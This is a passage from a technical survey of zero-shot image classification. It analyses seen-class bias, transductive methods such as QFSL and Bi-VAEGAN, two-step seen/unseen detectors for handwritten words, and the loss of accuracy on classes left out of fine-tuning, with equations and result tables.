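| Dataset | Unlabelled pictures | $A_{U\to U}$ | $A_{U\to T}$ | $A_{S\to T}$ | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | no | 61.5 | 21.4 | 89.6 | 34.6 |
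| AwA2 | yes | 87.3 | 76.4 | 88.1 | 81.8 |
| CUB | no | 59.6 | 15.6 | 86.3 | 26.5 |
| CUB | yes | 73.4 | 43.3 | 85.4 | 57.5 |

This training doesn't directly lower the scores of seen classes, but it still reduces the bias towards them. On AwA2, adding the seen classes to the list of possible answers lowered accuracy on unseen classes by 40 points without this training and by 11 points with it. Misplaced centres must have caused much of the bias there, since once the centre for an unseen animal sits among that animal's own pictures, few of those pictures are closer to the centre for a seen animal. On CUB, the drop only shrank from 44 points to 30, perhaps because many unseen birds look very similar to one of the 150 seen ones.

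### Quasi-Fully Supervised Learning

Song, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Transductive Unbiased Embedding for Zero-Shot Learning*, addressed the bias directly. Their network, QFSL, maps a picture into the space of class descriptions and scores each class by the inner product with its description. A single softmax covers all seen and unseen classes. Labelled pictures of seen classes contribute the usual cross-entropy. Each unlabelled picture contributes a *bias loss*,

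$$L_b = -\ln p_U, \qquad p_U = \sum_{c \in U} p_c,$$

which is small when the unseen classes together have most of the probability. A weight $\lambda$, normally 1, sets how much this loss counts.

If the classifier assigns the unseen classes a total probability of 0.2 for an unlabelled image, the bias loss for that image is 1.61. If the total is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss depends only on the total, not on how it is split among the unseen classes.

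To see what a training step does, write the loss in terms of the logits $z_c$:

$$L_b = \ln \sum_{k \in S \cup U} \exp(z_k) - \ln \sum_{k \in U} \exp(z_k).$$

The slope of the first term with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$ for every class. The slope of the second sum's logarithm is $p_c/p_U$ for an unseen class and zero for a seen one. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial z_c} = p_c \quad (c \in S), \qquad \frac{\partial L_b}{\partial z_c} = -\,p_c\,\frac{1-p_U}{p_U} \quad (c \in U).$$

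Training moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss, so it lowers the logit of every seen class and raises the logit of every unseen class. Within each group, each logit changes in proportion to its class's current probability.

Suppose pig and hippopotamus are the unseen classes, and the network gives a picture of a pig probabilities of 0.70 for horse, 0.10 for the other seen classes, 0.15 for hippopotamus and 0.05 for pig. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.6 for hippopotamus and −0.2 for pig, so training raises the logit of the wrong unseen class three times as much as that of the right one. If a step changed each logit by the size of its slope, the probability of hippopotamus would rise to 0.35 and that of pig to 0.08, while horse would fall to 0.45. After a second step, the network would classify the picture as a hippopotamus.

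Ordinary cross-entropy gives the same slopes when its target is the network's current guess among the unseen classes, here 75% hippopotamus and 25% pig. The bias loss adds the information that the picture shows some unseen class, but the choice among those classes depends on what the network has learned from the seen classes and the descriptions.

Even so, when only unseen classes were possible answers, the bias loss raised QFSL's accuracy from 63.5% to 79.7% on AwA2, from 58.8% to 72.1% on CUB and from 56.2% to 58.3% on SUN. More than half of the network's predictions were already correct before it used the unlabelled images. Reinforcing a correct prediction also changes the predictions for similar images, which probably explains the gain.

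*Zero-Shot Learning via Class-Conditioned Deep Generative Models* (2017) uses unlabelled images in a term that sharpens the probabilities among the unseen classes, so that the most likely one dominates. This term complements the bias loss, which affects the total probability those classes get, by changing only how that total is divided among them.

### Results, and the loss of seen accuracy on SUN

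Many transductive methods train on the same images they are tested on. This would be a problem for QFSL, because training would already have taught the network that those images show unseen classes. Song and colleagues therefore split the unlabelled images into two halves and trained a separate model on each. They tested each model on the other half and averaged the results.

They compared QFSL with calibrated stacking, the 2016 offset, and with a two-step method like the novelty detection described earlier, except that its detector trains on the labelled seen pictures and the unlabelled unseen ones. These are the results in per cent, with every class as a possible answer:

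| Dataset | Measure | Calibrated stacking | Detector, GoogLeNet | QFSL, GoogLeNet | QFSL, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | Seen accuracy | 77.6 | 72.8 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| AwA2 | Unseen accuracy | 45.3 | 52.1 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| AwA2 | H | 57.2 | 60.7 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| CUB | Seen accuracy | 49.4 | 48.1 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| CUB | Unseen accuracy | 48.1 | 33.3 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| CUB | H | 48.7 | 39.4 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
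| SUN | Seen accuracy | 22.0 | 18.5 | 33.6 | 31.2 |
| SUN | Unseen accuracy | 44.9 | 30.9 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| SUN | H | 29.5 | 23.1 | 41.7 | 38.8 |

The detector is a fairer comparison for QFSL than calibrated stacking, because it uses the same unlabelled pictures as QFSL and calibrated stacking does not use them. With the same type of network, QFSL's H was 15 points higher than the detector's on AwA2, 34 points higher on CUB and 19 points higher on SUN.

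Image features may explain some of QFSL's lead over other methods. Song and colleagues found that QFSL did better on AwA2 and CUB when they also trained the network that extracts the features, which most competing methods leave fixed. With fine-tuned features, even f-CLSWGAN scored higher than QFSL on CUB (79.7) without unlabelled images.

On SUN, QFSL had lower seen accuracy than some older methods. SynC classified 43.3% of the pictures of seen scenes correctly, compared with 33.6% for QFSL with GoogLeNet and 31.2% with ResNet-101. But SynC classified only 7.9% of the pictures of unseen scenes correctly, and calibrated stacking reduced seen accuracy even more than QFSL did. Song and colleagues attribute ResNet-101's weaker result to overfitting, because SUN has only about 20 pictures per class.

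They also varied the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 10, using the smaller network AlexNet. Seen accuracy fell steadily as the weight rose. Unseen accuracy was highest at weights between 0.5 and 2, and fell above that. Too large a weight on the bias loss makes training put less emphasis on learning the link between pictures and descriptions, so the network gets worse at telling the unseen classes apart. Increasing the offset, by contrast, can never lower unseen accuracy.

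The unlabelled images helped more when there were more seen classes. Song and colleagues kept the same 72 unseen scene classes from SUN and varied the number of seen classes from 100 to 645. As the number of seen classes grew, so did QFSL's lead over a version trained without unlabelled images, while the two had similar accuracy on the seen classes.

### Self-training and attribute-induced bias elimination

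*Self-training* uses a model's own predictions as training labels. In the version that *Transductive Zero-Shot Learning with a Self-training dictionary approach* (2017) describes, a model trained on the seen classes predicts labels for the unlabelled images. The method then adds the most reliable predictions to the training data, refits the model and repeats until every image has a label.

Li, Min and Fu (2019), in *Rethinking Zero-Shot Learning*, keep the predicted label for an unlabelled image only if its score is higher than the runner-up's by a set factor. They warn that training on these images alone would strongly bias the classifier towards *unseen* classes, so they also train on labelled images of seen classes.

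Some of the labels will still be wrong. To reduce their effect, Li and colleagues replace the usual loss $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the network gives the assigned class, with $(1-p^q)/q$. This becomes the usual loss as $q$ approaches 0, and it equals $1-p$ at $q = 1$. When $p = 0.01$, the slope with respect to $p$ is −100 under the usual loss but −1 at $q = 1$, so labels that the network gives a low probability influence training much less.

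Yao, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute-Induced Bias Eliminating for Transductive Zero-Shot Learning*, address four mismatches, with a separate component for each:

- *Pictures and descriptions of seen classes.* Their system, AIBE, fits each description to the average features of the class's pictures, rather than to every picture separately.
- *Pictures of seen and unseen classes.* One network learns to give an unlabelled picture the same features that a slowly changing copy of the network gives to an altered version of it, such as a mirror image.
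- *Descriptions of seen and unseen classes.* A graph links classes with similar attributes, so that related classes influence each other's position.
- *Pictures and descriptions of unseen classes.* AIBE moves unseen descriptions towards the unlabelled pictures nearest to them.

The last component deals with projection domain shift, and it mattered most on AwA2. It raised accuracy there from 63.0% to 87.4% when only unseen classes were possible answers. The altered pictures added less than one percentage point on AwA2 and about three on CUB and SUN.

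When the seen classes were also possible answers, accuracy on unseen classes fell to 75.4% on AwA2 and from 72.7% to 56.1% on SUN. Yao and colleagues concede that AIBE may not suit generalized zero-shot learning, because it has no step that decides whether a picture shows a seen or an unseen class.

### Is it still zero-shot learning?

The main objection to these methods is that somebody has to know that the unlabelled pictures show only unseen classes. This knowledge doesn't identify which pictures show a pig, but it rules out seen classes such as horse, and mistaking unseen classes for seen ones is exactly the error a biased classifier makes. Song and colleagues themselves call it "supervisory information". Their split into two halves keeps the test pictures out of training, but the pictures in the training half are still known to show only unseen classes.

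In practice, images of seen and unseen classes usually arrive together. A wildlife camera, for example, photographs both familiar and new species, and removing the familiar ones requires either a person to check the images or a classifier without seen-class bias. Li and colleagues, who use transductive learning, say that transductive learning is more like semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training examples have labels.

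A mixed pool would affect QFSL in a predictable way. Suppose half of the unlabelled pictures show seen classes, in the same proportions as the labelled ones. The network then gets horses with two conflicting instructions: the labelled ones should go to "horse", and the unlabelled ones, with half the total weight, should go to any unseen class. If it can't tell the two sets of horses apart, the loss for horses is proportional to

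$$-\ln p_{horse} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \ln p_U.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is smallest when horse has a probability of two thirds and the unseen classes share the remaining third. With $\lambda = 2$, horse and the unseen classes get half each. The classifier might still label clear pictures of horses correctly, but it would assign many doubtful ones to unseen classes. Song and colleagues trained only on pure pools, so their results don't show how large the effect would be.

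Defenders reply that the approach is practical because nobody has to match pictures with class names. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Bi-directional Distribution Alignment for Transductive Zero-Shot Learning*, and Yao and colleagues even consider the transductive setting more realistic than the inductive one. Not having to name each picture does save work, but the pictures of unseen classes still have to be separated from those of seen ones. Sometimes they arrive already separated, for example when a shop receives a folder of photographs of its new products, or a camera stands in a region where none of the seen animals live. A transductive method is a reasonable choice in those cases.

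Researchers also disagree about which methods count as transductive. Pourpanah and colleagues report that some call generators such as f-CLSWGAN "semantic transductive" because they use descriptions of the unseen classes to produce training examples. But these descriptions are part of the basic zero-shot task, whereas a pool of images known to come from unseen classes gives the model information that no description contains.

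### Mixed and contaminated pools

Wan and colleagues tested a weaker assumption by adding 8,000 pictures from aPY, which belonged to neither the seen nor the unseen animal classes, to the unlabelled AwA2 pictures. With only unseen classes as possible answers, WDVSc's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 60.8%, slightly below the 61.5% of the version that used no unlabelled pictures. The extra pictures had shifted the clusters, so the network learned to match its descriptions to the wrong centres.

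To fix this, they filter the pool first, keeping a picture only if it lies close enough to one of the centres predicted for the unseen classes. They base the distance limit on how widely pictures of a single seen class spread. Filtering raised accuracy to 78.3%, which recovered about two thirds of the loss.

Pictures of seen animals would be harder to filter out than these unrelated ones, because many lie close to the predicted centre of some unseen animal. The test shows that a transductive method can tolerate some contamination, but it doesn't cover a mixture of seen and unseen animals, which matters most for seen-class bias.

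Wan and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the number of clusters must equal the number of unseen classes. With 5 clusters for the 10 unseen animal classes, WDVSc reached 66.3%, and with 8 it reached 75.1%. Even a coarse grouping was better than none, but most of the gain required close to the right number of clusters.

Liu, Dong and Hu (2021), in *Hardness Sampling for Self-Training Based Transductive Zero-Shot Learning*, criticise earlier work for training on the unseen-class pictures as a separate set, and propose a stricter test. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the unlabelled training pictures in this setting include both seen and unseen classes, with nothing to mark which are which. Wang and colleagues left those results out of their comparison because the setting is harder. This keeps the comparison fair, but the usual ranking of transductive methods therefore covers only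 the easier setting.

### Bi-VAEGAN and the shares of the unseen classes

Some transductive methods also need the proportion of the pool that belongs to each unseen class. One is Bi-VAEGAN, by Wang and colleagues, which extends the generator f-VAEGAN. In f-VAEGAN, one critic evaluates features of seen classes together with their descriptions. Bi-VAEGAN adds a second critic for the unlabelled images. Because these images have no descriptions, the second critic checks only whether a feature looks like one from the pool.

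Bi-VAEGAN adds a network that estimates attributes from features, the reverse of what the generator does. This network learns from labelled pictures of the seen classes. It also learns to make its estimates for the unlabelled pictures resemble, as a group, the descriptions of the unseen classes. The generator must then produce features from which this network can recover the original description. When only unseen classes were possible answers, adding this network raised accuracy on AwA2 from 91.6% to 95.5%, and scaling the features differently raised it to 95.8%.

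The second critic compares the whole pool with a batch of synthetic features, so the batch must contain each class in the right proportion. Suppose the pool has 80 horses and 20 seals, but the developers assume equal shares. The generator then produces 50 features labelled "horse" and 50 labelled "seal". It can still match the pool by making 30 of the "seal" features look like horses, but those 30 are then mislabelled.

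In AwA2, the unseen classes differ greatly in size, and the wrong class prior was very costly. These are Bi-VAEGAN's accuracies with only unseen classes as possible answers:

| Class shares used in training | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 95.8 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Equal shares | 60.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Shares estimated from clusters | 85.6 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

Wang and colleagues estimate the shares by clustering the unlabelled pictures, starting from the current classifier's predictions, and counting the pictures in each cluster. This recovered most of the loss on AwA2. On CUB and SUN, where the unseen classes are about equally common, it did slightly worse than assuming equal shares.

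Bi-VAEGAN's best-known results, including an H of 90.4 on AwA2, assume that the true share of each unseen class in the unlabelled pool is known. Developers would have to count labels to get those shares, and they don't have the labels. When Bi-VAEGAN assumes equal shares instead, its accuracy on AwA2 is 60.3%, lower than the roughly 68% that f-CLSWGAN-style generators reached without unlabelled images.

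Ye, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Feature Generating Framework for Transductive Zero-shot Learning*, traced the damage mainly to the second critic. Accuracy on AwA2 fell from 95.8% to 75.6% when they gave equal shares only to the critic, and to 86.2% when they gave them only to the generator. They also proved that matching the pool as a whole doesn't guarantee a match for each class, as in the example of the horses and seals.

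I-VAEGAN adds another critic. The system estimates the attributes of each unlabelled picture, then generates a synthetic feature from that estimate and has the critic compare it with the picture's real feature. If the estimates are accurate, the synthetic features automatically have the same class proportions as the unlabelled pictures.

In practice, I-VAEGAN was almost as sensitive to the shares as Bi-VAEGAN. Its accuracy on AwA2 was 95.9% with the true shares but 62.7% with equal shares, 2.4 points above Bi-VAEGAN. One likely reason is that it keeps the old critic alongside the new one. With estimated shares, the new critic added 0.1 points on AwA2, and a better attribute estimator accounted for the other 2.9 points of the gain.

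The table shows H for the main transductive methods in this section. All of them train on pools that contain only unseen classes.

| Method | Year | Uses true class shares | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QFSL, ResNet-101 | 2018 | no | 77.4 | 73.2 | 38.8 |
| WDVSc | 2019 | no | 81.8 | 57.5 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2019 | no | 84.8 | 62.3 | 51.0 |
| AIBE | 2020 | no | 82.5 | 75.5 | 52.1 |
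| Bi-VAEGAN | 2023 | yes | 90.4 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| I-VAEGAN | 2024 | yes | 91.2 | 72.1 | 55.4 |

The advantage of unlabelled images is clearest on AwA2, where the unseen animals form well-separated clusters. On CUB, Ye and colleagues list an H of 73.8 for ReZSL, an inductive method that uses neither unlabelled images nor class shares. This is higher than I-VAEGAN's H.

ZeroDiff++ scored higher than all of these in 2026, but it also relies on a pool of pictures that show only unseen classes. *A Zero-shot Learning Method Based on Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids collecting a pool by using the image generator Dall-E to make pictures of the unseen classes. This removes the need to sort pictures of unseen classes from the rest, but Dall-E may have learned what those classes look like from captioned pictures, as vision-language models do. Vision-language models can also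 use unlabelled test pictures transductively.

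## Deciding first whether an input is familiar: handwritten words

AIBE and ZeroDiff++ choose well among unseen classes, but neither has a step that first decides whether a picture shows an unseen class. In a two-step design, a *detector* makes that decision, and a classifier then chooses only among the seen classes or only among the unseen ones. Because the classifier never compares a seen class with an unseen one, higher scores for seen classes can't bias its choice toward them. The detector can still be biased, though, and when it is wrong, the classifier can't choose the correct class.

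### The arithmetic of two steps

A picture of an unseen class gets the right label only if the detector sends it to the unseen group and the classifier then picks the right class there. The accuracy is therefore

$$A_{U\to T} = d_U \times a_U,$$

where $d_U$ is the share of these pictures that the detector sends to the unseen group and $a_U$ is the classifier's accuracy on the pictures it gets. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, $a_U$ equals $A_{U\to U}$. The same formula holds for seen classes.

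Bhatt, Rai and colleagues (2021), in *Pho(SC)-CTC*, tested Pho(SC)Net, a network that recognises handwritten words. It got 86% of the pictures of unseen words right when only unseen words were possible answers, and 77% when seen words were possible too. If a detector first decided whether each word was seen or unseen, and found 95% of the unseen words, accuracy on unseen words would rise from 77% to 0.95 × 0.86, or 82%. If it found only 85% of them, accuracy would fall to 73%. The detector would therefore need to find more than about 90% of the unseen words (0.77/0.86) to improve accuracy on them.

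Even a perfect detector couldn't raise this network's accuracy above 86% when words are compared by cosine similarity, as in the figures above. With straight-line distance, accuracy was 90% among unseen words alone but only 66% in the joint choice, where distance is clearly worse than cosine similarity. But a detector can make distance the better measure. With one that finds 90% of the unseen words, distance would give 81% accuracy, compared with 77% for cosine similarity.

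The detector also limits accuracy on seen words. Pho(SC)Net got 93% of them right in the joint choice, so a detector that recognises only 90% of them as seen will lower that figure.

### Words as classes

In *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning*, Chew, Chanda and colleagues (2026) used a two-step design to improve on Pho(SC)Net. They tested it on IAM, a collection of English handwriting, with 7,898 seen words and 509 unseen ones. Each word is a class. Two words may differ by a single letter, and the same word looks different in each person's handwriting.

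The class description is a list of 769 numbers computed from the spelling, so nobody has to write attributes by hand. Of these, 165 count simple shapes, such as circles and vertical lines, in different parts of the word. Another 504 record which characters appear in each part, and 100 record pairs of letters in each half. Dividing the word into parts helps distinguish anagrams such as "listen" and "silent", which have the same letters in each half but different first thirds, "li" and "si". The network learns to estimate all 769 numbers from a picture, and the predicted word is the one whose description is nearest to the estimate.

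Seen-class bias is fairly mild on IAM but far stronger on George Washington's papers, where Bhatt and colleagues also tested Pho(SC)Net, with fewer than 500 seen words. The network's accuracy on unseen words was 60% to 80% when it could choose only among them, but 15% to 35% when seen words were also possible answers. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the better results on IAM to its much larger training vocabulary, from which the network can learn more about how words relate to one another. Chew and colleagues did not test their correction on the Washington papers.

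### Seen words that stand in for unseen ones

Chew and colleagues train their detector much as others tune an offset, with some of the seen words standing in for unseen ones:

1. They hold out about 10% of the seen words, with all their pictures.
2. They train an embedding model, which estimates the 769 numbers, on about 70% of the pictures of the other words.
3. They run this model on the pictures it did not train on. Its outputs for the held-out words become "unseen" examples, and its outputs for the other words become "seen" examples. They add artificial outputs with mostly extreme values as further "unseen" examples.
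4. They train 50 or 500 small networks to tell the two groups apart, each on 80% of these examples.

They repeat all this with different held-out words, to get 5 or 21 embedding models that each have their own set of small networks.

When a new picture arrives, the small networks vote on whether its word is "seen". Chew and colleagues set the threshold for "seen" well above half because the votes lean towards it. They attribute this to the bias of the embedding model, but the training examples may contribute. By the proportions above, they include about 2.7 real pictures of "seen" words for each real picture of a held-out word. The artificial examples probably do little to offset this, since they look unlike real ones.

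Each embedding model then picks the nearest word in the chosen group. For a picture judged "unseen", that group contains the 509 unseen words and the roughly 790 words held out from that model. The final answer is the word that the most embedding models pick, with ties going to the closest match.

Running hundreds of small networks on 769 numbers is slow, so in most versions Chew and colleagues first reduce the list to 15 or 30 numbers. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the descriptions vary most. The first 15 directions cover 62% of the variation between words, and the first 30 cover 76%.

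### What the gain of over 20% refers to

These results are percentages, with all 8,407 words as possible answers. When the detector labels an input "seen", one version uses a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) instead of the nearest match, and another uses logistic regression (a linear classifier).

| Numbers given to the detector | Choice among seen words | Embedding models | Votes needed for "seen" | Unseen accuracy | Seen accuracy | H |
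|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector (Pho(SC)Net) | nearest match | 1 | – | 77 | 93 | 84 |
| 769 | nearest match | 21 | 50 of 50 | 93.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| 30 | nearest match | 5 | 446 of 500 | 91.6 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| 15 | nearest match | 5 | 441 of 500 | 90.5 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| 15 | random forest | 5 | 426 of 500 | 90.5 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| 15 | logistic regression | 5 | 436 of 500 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 86.3 |

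Chew and colleagues report a relative improvement of over 20%, based on accuracy on unseen words rising from 77% to 93.1% (16 percentage points, or 21% of 77). Only the version with 21 embedding models and all 769 numbers improves this much. The versions with 15 numbers gain 17% to 18% by the same measure. H rises by at most 9%, and accuracy on seen words falls in every version.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common unseen words are. IAM's test set has 538 pictures of unseen words and 1,108 of seen ones. On this set, Pho(SC)Net gets about 88% right overall, the best new version 91%, and the 15-number version with nearest matching 87%. The best new version is more accurate overall than Pho(SC)Net if more than about 14% of the pictures show unseen words.

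The detector can't account for the whole gain. With a perfect detector, a single Pho(SC)Net would get 86% of the unseen words right, or 90% with straight-line distance. The new system does better than both, even though its "unseen" group has more than twice as many words to choose from. Combining several embedding models must therefore have improved the choice within the group. Chew and colleagues didn't test the embedding models without the detectors, or with a simple offset, so we don't know how much each part contributed. They also don't say which pictures they used to choose the thresholds. If they used the test pictures, the results are somewhat too optimistic.

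The results support using 15 numbers for detection, but the nearest-match versions still appear to use the full list to choose the word. The random forest and logistic regression use 15 numbers to choose among seen words and are only slightly less accurate. The larger drop from the best version could come from the shorter list or from using 5 embedding models instead of 21. The best version took about a week to compute, and each of the others took up to three days.

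### Why the threshold should be above half

Chew and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a vote with the right threshold makes few mistakes. Suppose each of $L$ detectors is trained on its own selection of the seen words. Detector $k$ labels a word from its selection "unseen" with probability $\alpha_k$, and any other word "seen" with probability $\beta_k$.

A picture of an unseen word gets $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k$ "seen" votes on average. A picture of a seen word gets more, because each detector that trained on the word adds $1-\alpha_k-\beta_k$ to the average. This is positive if the detector is better than chance. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest total that any seen word gains in this way. The threshold should then lie between $\mu$ and $\mu+\Delta$, and Chew and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two, rounded up:

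$$m = \left\lceil \frac{2\mu(\mu+\Delta)}{2\mu+\Delta} \right\rceil.$$

The probability of calling a seen word "unseen" is at most $e^{-\delta^2(\mu+\Delta)/2}$, and the probability of calling an unseen word "seen" is at most $e^{-\delta^2\mu/(2+\delta)}$, where $\delta = \Delta/(2\mu+\Delta)$. If $\mu$ and $\Delta$ grow in proportion to the number of detectors, both bounds shrink exponentially with that number.

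For example, suppose 21 independent detectors have $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, and 19 of them trained on each seen word. Unseen words then get 12.6 "seen" votes on average and seen words get 18.3, so the threshold is 15.

| Votes needed for "seen" | Unseen words called "seen" | Seen words called "unseen" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (a majority) | 83% | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 20% | 1% |
| 21 (all) | under 0.01% | 95% |

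A simple majority vote fails because each detector calls most unseen words "seen". Chew and colleagues argue against requiring a unanimous vote because it would call too many seen words "unseen". The formulas give very loose bounds here, guaranteeing only that the two error rates at a threshold of 15 are below 82% and 73%.

The proof requires the detectors' errors to be independent. Chew and colleagues suggest training them on separate data, but this isn't enough, because all the detectors receive the same picture and a smudged word may mislead them all. The proof also describes a different vote from the one in the experiments, where the small networks that vote share one embedding model, one selection of words and most of their training examples. Adding more of these networks averages out the randomness of training, but not the errors they all share. This may be why the best version could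 require all 50 votes and still recognise 90% of the seen words.

Another theorem by Chew and colleagues assumes *exchangeability* instead of independence, which means only that the detectors could swap places without changing the probabilities. Its proof misapplies an inequality from Barber (2024), *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*. The inequality limits how far a weighted sum can be from a value based on the votes' own average, but Chew and colleagues use it as if it limited the distance from the expected value. The theorem's conclusion can't hold in general, because 21 identical copies of one detector are exchangeable, and their combined vote is wrong exactly as often as a single copy is.

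### When the detector is wrong

If the detector sends a picture to the wrong group, the classifier can't give the right answer, however good it is. In the system of Chew and colleagues, other embedding models can outvote the mistake. Atzmon and Chechik (2018), in *Adaptive Confidence Smoothing for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, avoid a firm decision altogether. Their system, COSMO, has one classifier for seen classes and another for unseen ones, and weights their answers by the detector's probabilities:

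$$p(y) = p(y|S)\,p(S) + p(y|U)\,p(U).$$

Suppose a picture shows a giraffe, an unseen class, but the detector gives "seen" a probability of 0.55. The seen classifier gives deer 0.5, and the unseen classifier gives giraffe 0.9. A firm decision would rule out giraffe. A soft combination weights the scores instead, giving 0.28 for deer and 0.41 for giraffe, so it gets the right answer. Soft combination helps most when the detector is only slightly wrong and the correct classifier is confident.

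It can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose the picture shows a deer and the detector gives "seen" a probability of 0.6. The seen classifier gives deer 0.6, but the unseen classifier, whose classes don't include deer, gives giraffe 0.95. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for deer and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for giraffe, so the picture is labelled a giraffe.

COSMO reduces this problem by making each classifier less certain when the detector thinks the picture belongs to the other group. For the unseen classifier, the adjusted probability is

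$$p'(y|U) = p(U)\,p(y|U) + \frac{1-p(U)}{|U|}.$$

With 10 unseen classes, the adjustment lowers the giraffe score from 0.95 to 0.44. With 40 seen classes, it lowers the deer score from 0.60 to 0.37. After weighting, deer scores higher than giraffe, 0.22 to 0.18.

With a simple detector, the soft combination without this adjustment raised H from 35.1 to 37.3 on SUN and from 44.6 to 46.8 on CUB, but lowered it from 58.3 to 57.7 on AwA. Adding the adjustment raised H to 40.8 on SUN, 49.6 on CUB and 63.6 on AwA. The full system, which has a better detector trained on held-out classes, also scored 63.6 on AwA. An offset applied to the same zero-shot model scored 54.5, although COSMO also had a separately trained classifier for seen classes.

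### Detectors compared with an offset

In *A Gating Model for Bias Calibration in Generalized Zero-shot Learning*, Kwon and AlRegib (2022) argue for a firm decision, because a soft combination still lets biased seen-class scores affect the result. Their system uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to place pictures and class descriptions in a common space. Its detector compares the picture's distance to the nearest seen-class description with its distance to the nearest unseen-class description. On AwA2, the system raised H from 40.0 to 67.2.

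Most of that gain came from the simplest version, which is equivalent to applying an offset. Its detector labels an input "unseen" when $e^{D_S}/e^{D_U}$ exceeds a threshold, where $D_S$ and $D_U$ are the two distances, and the method then picks the nearest description in the chosen group. Because the detector's test depends only on the difference $D_S - D_U$, this version is another form of calibrated stacking. It reached an H of 65.3. The rest of the gain came from a separately trained classifier for seen classes and a further distance measure.

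Novelty scores work better when they use both distances. Kwon and AlRegib also measured how often a random picture of an unseen class gets a higher novelty score than a random picture of a seen class. On AwA2, this happened 69% of the time when the score was only the distance to the nearest seen description, and 93% of the time when it was the ratio. This fits the weak results of the 2016 novelty detectors, which also ignored the unseen descriptions.

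Wang, Pang and Zhu (2020), in *Domain segmentation and adjustment for generalized zero-shot learning*, use a detector to divide pictures into seen, unseen and uncertain groups, and apply an offset only to the uncertain ones. On AwA, H was 56.3 without correction, 63.5 with the three groups alone, 64.9 with an offset for every picture, and 66.0 with both methods combined. Adding the detector therefore raised H by only about one point over the offset alone.

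Some detectors have to work without the unseen descriptions, because the new classes aren't known in advance. Montoya Sanchez, Kotal and Piplai (2026), in *SMETA-ZSL*, classify malware, where new families keep appearing. Their detector measures how many standard deviations the highest score for a seen family is above the average for all seen families. If no seen family stands out, the system chooses among the new families, using descriptions taken from analysts' reports. They report that the whole system, not the detector alone, gains an average of 10.8 points over earlier methods on seven datasets. Malware from a family that no report describes would still get a wrong name, because the system must choose one from its list.

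## Fine-tuning on half the classes: what is lost and what is only hidden

Fine-tuning can bias a classifier against classes it has already learned from labelled pictures, much as zero-shot classifiers are biased against classes they never had labelled pictures of. Suppose a classifier has learned many animals from photographs, and a developer wants it to recognise sketches but has labelled sketches of only half the animals. Fine-tuning on those sketches makes the classifier much better at recognising the animals they show, but it then rarely names the other animals (the absent classes).

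Fine-tuning may erase what the model knew about the absent classes, in which case developers have to protect that knowledge during training. If the model still has the knowledge but its scores don't reflect it, an offset applied afterwards might be enough.

### The loss read as forgetting

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, measured the loss of accuracy on Office-Home, a dataset of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. They trained a network on all 65 classes in one style, then fine-tuned it on 30 of them in another. Over six pairs of styles, average accuracy on the 35 classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 65.7% to 22.4%. Accuracy over all classes fell from 63.9% to 53.5%, so fine-tuning made the network worse overall.

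Such errors can be dangerous. Tu and colleagues chose six pairs of similar-looking fungi, each with one toxic and one harmless member, and fine-tuned CLIP on only the harmless ones. The share of toxic fungi that it labelled harmless rose from 46.7% to 96.7%.

They read the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has learned, and built a remedy with four parts:

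- They repeatedly train on several subsets of the data, each with three classes left out, and average the resulting changes. All the subsets share the new style but differ in their classes, so averaging should keep the adaptation to the style and cancel some of the bias towards particular classes.
- They freeze the last layer, which turns features into logits.
- They penalise changes in how the model divides probability among the absent classes.
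- They penalise features that collapse into a few dimensions.

On Office-Home, the full method reached 66.5% accuracy on the classes absent from fine-tuning and 72.0% overall. On the fungi dataset, the method still labelled 83.3% of the toxic fungi as harmless.

### Four datasets, and the size of the drop

Mai and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out which part of the model the fine-tuning had damaged. They used these designs:

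- On Office-Home, they kept the six pairs of styles and the split into 30 fine-tuned and 35 absent classes.
- From VTAB, a collection of varied recognition tasks, they took eight datasets, including textures, flowers and satellite pictures. They started from CLIP, used its representations of the class names as the last layer, and fine-tuned on half the classes of each dataset.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-S has sketches of all 1,000. They started from ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet-1K photographs, and fine-tuned it on half the classes of each.

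They tested every model on all classes in the new style. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, average accuracy on the fine-tuned classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. On VTAB, accuracy on the left-out classes fell from 57.4% to 39.1%.

### Locating the damage

Mai and colleagues first tested the features without the last layer. They averaged the features of some held-out pictures of each class, then assigned every test picture to the class with the nearest average. This *nearest-class-mean* test needs labelled pictures of the absent classes, so it can help diagnose the problem but not correct it. If fine-tuning had ruined the features for those classes, accuracy on them should have fallen in this test.

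With all classes as possible answers, nearest-mean accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet variants and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. In most cases, training on sketches of some classes had improved the features for sketches of the others. There were some exceptions, including the flowers in VTAB, where accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.5%.

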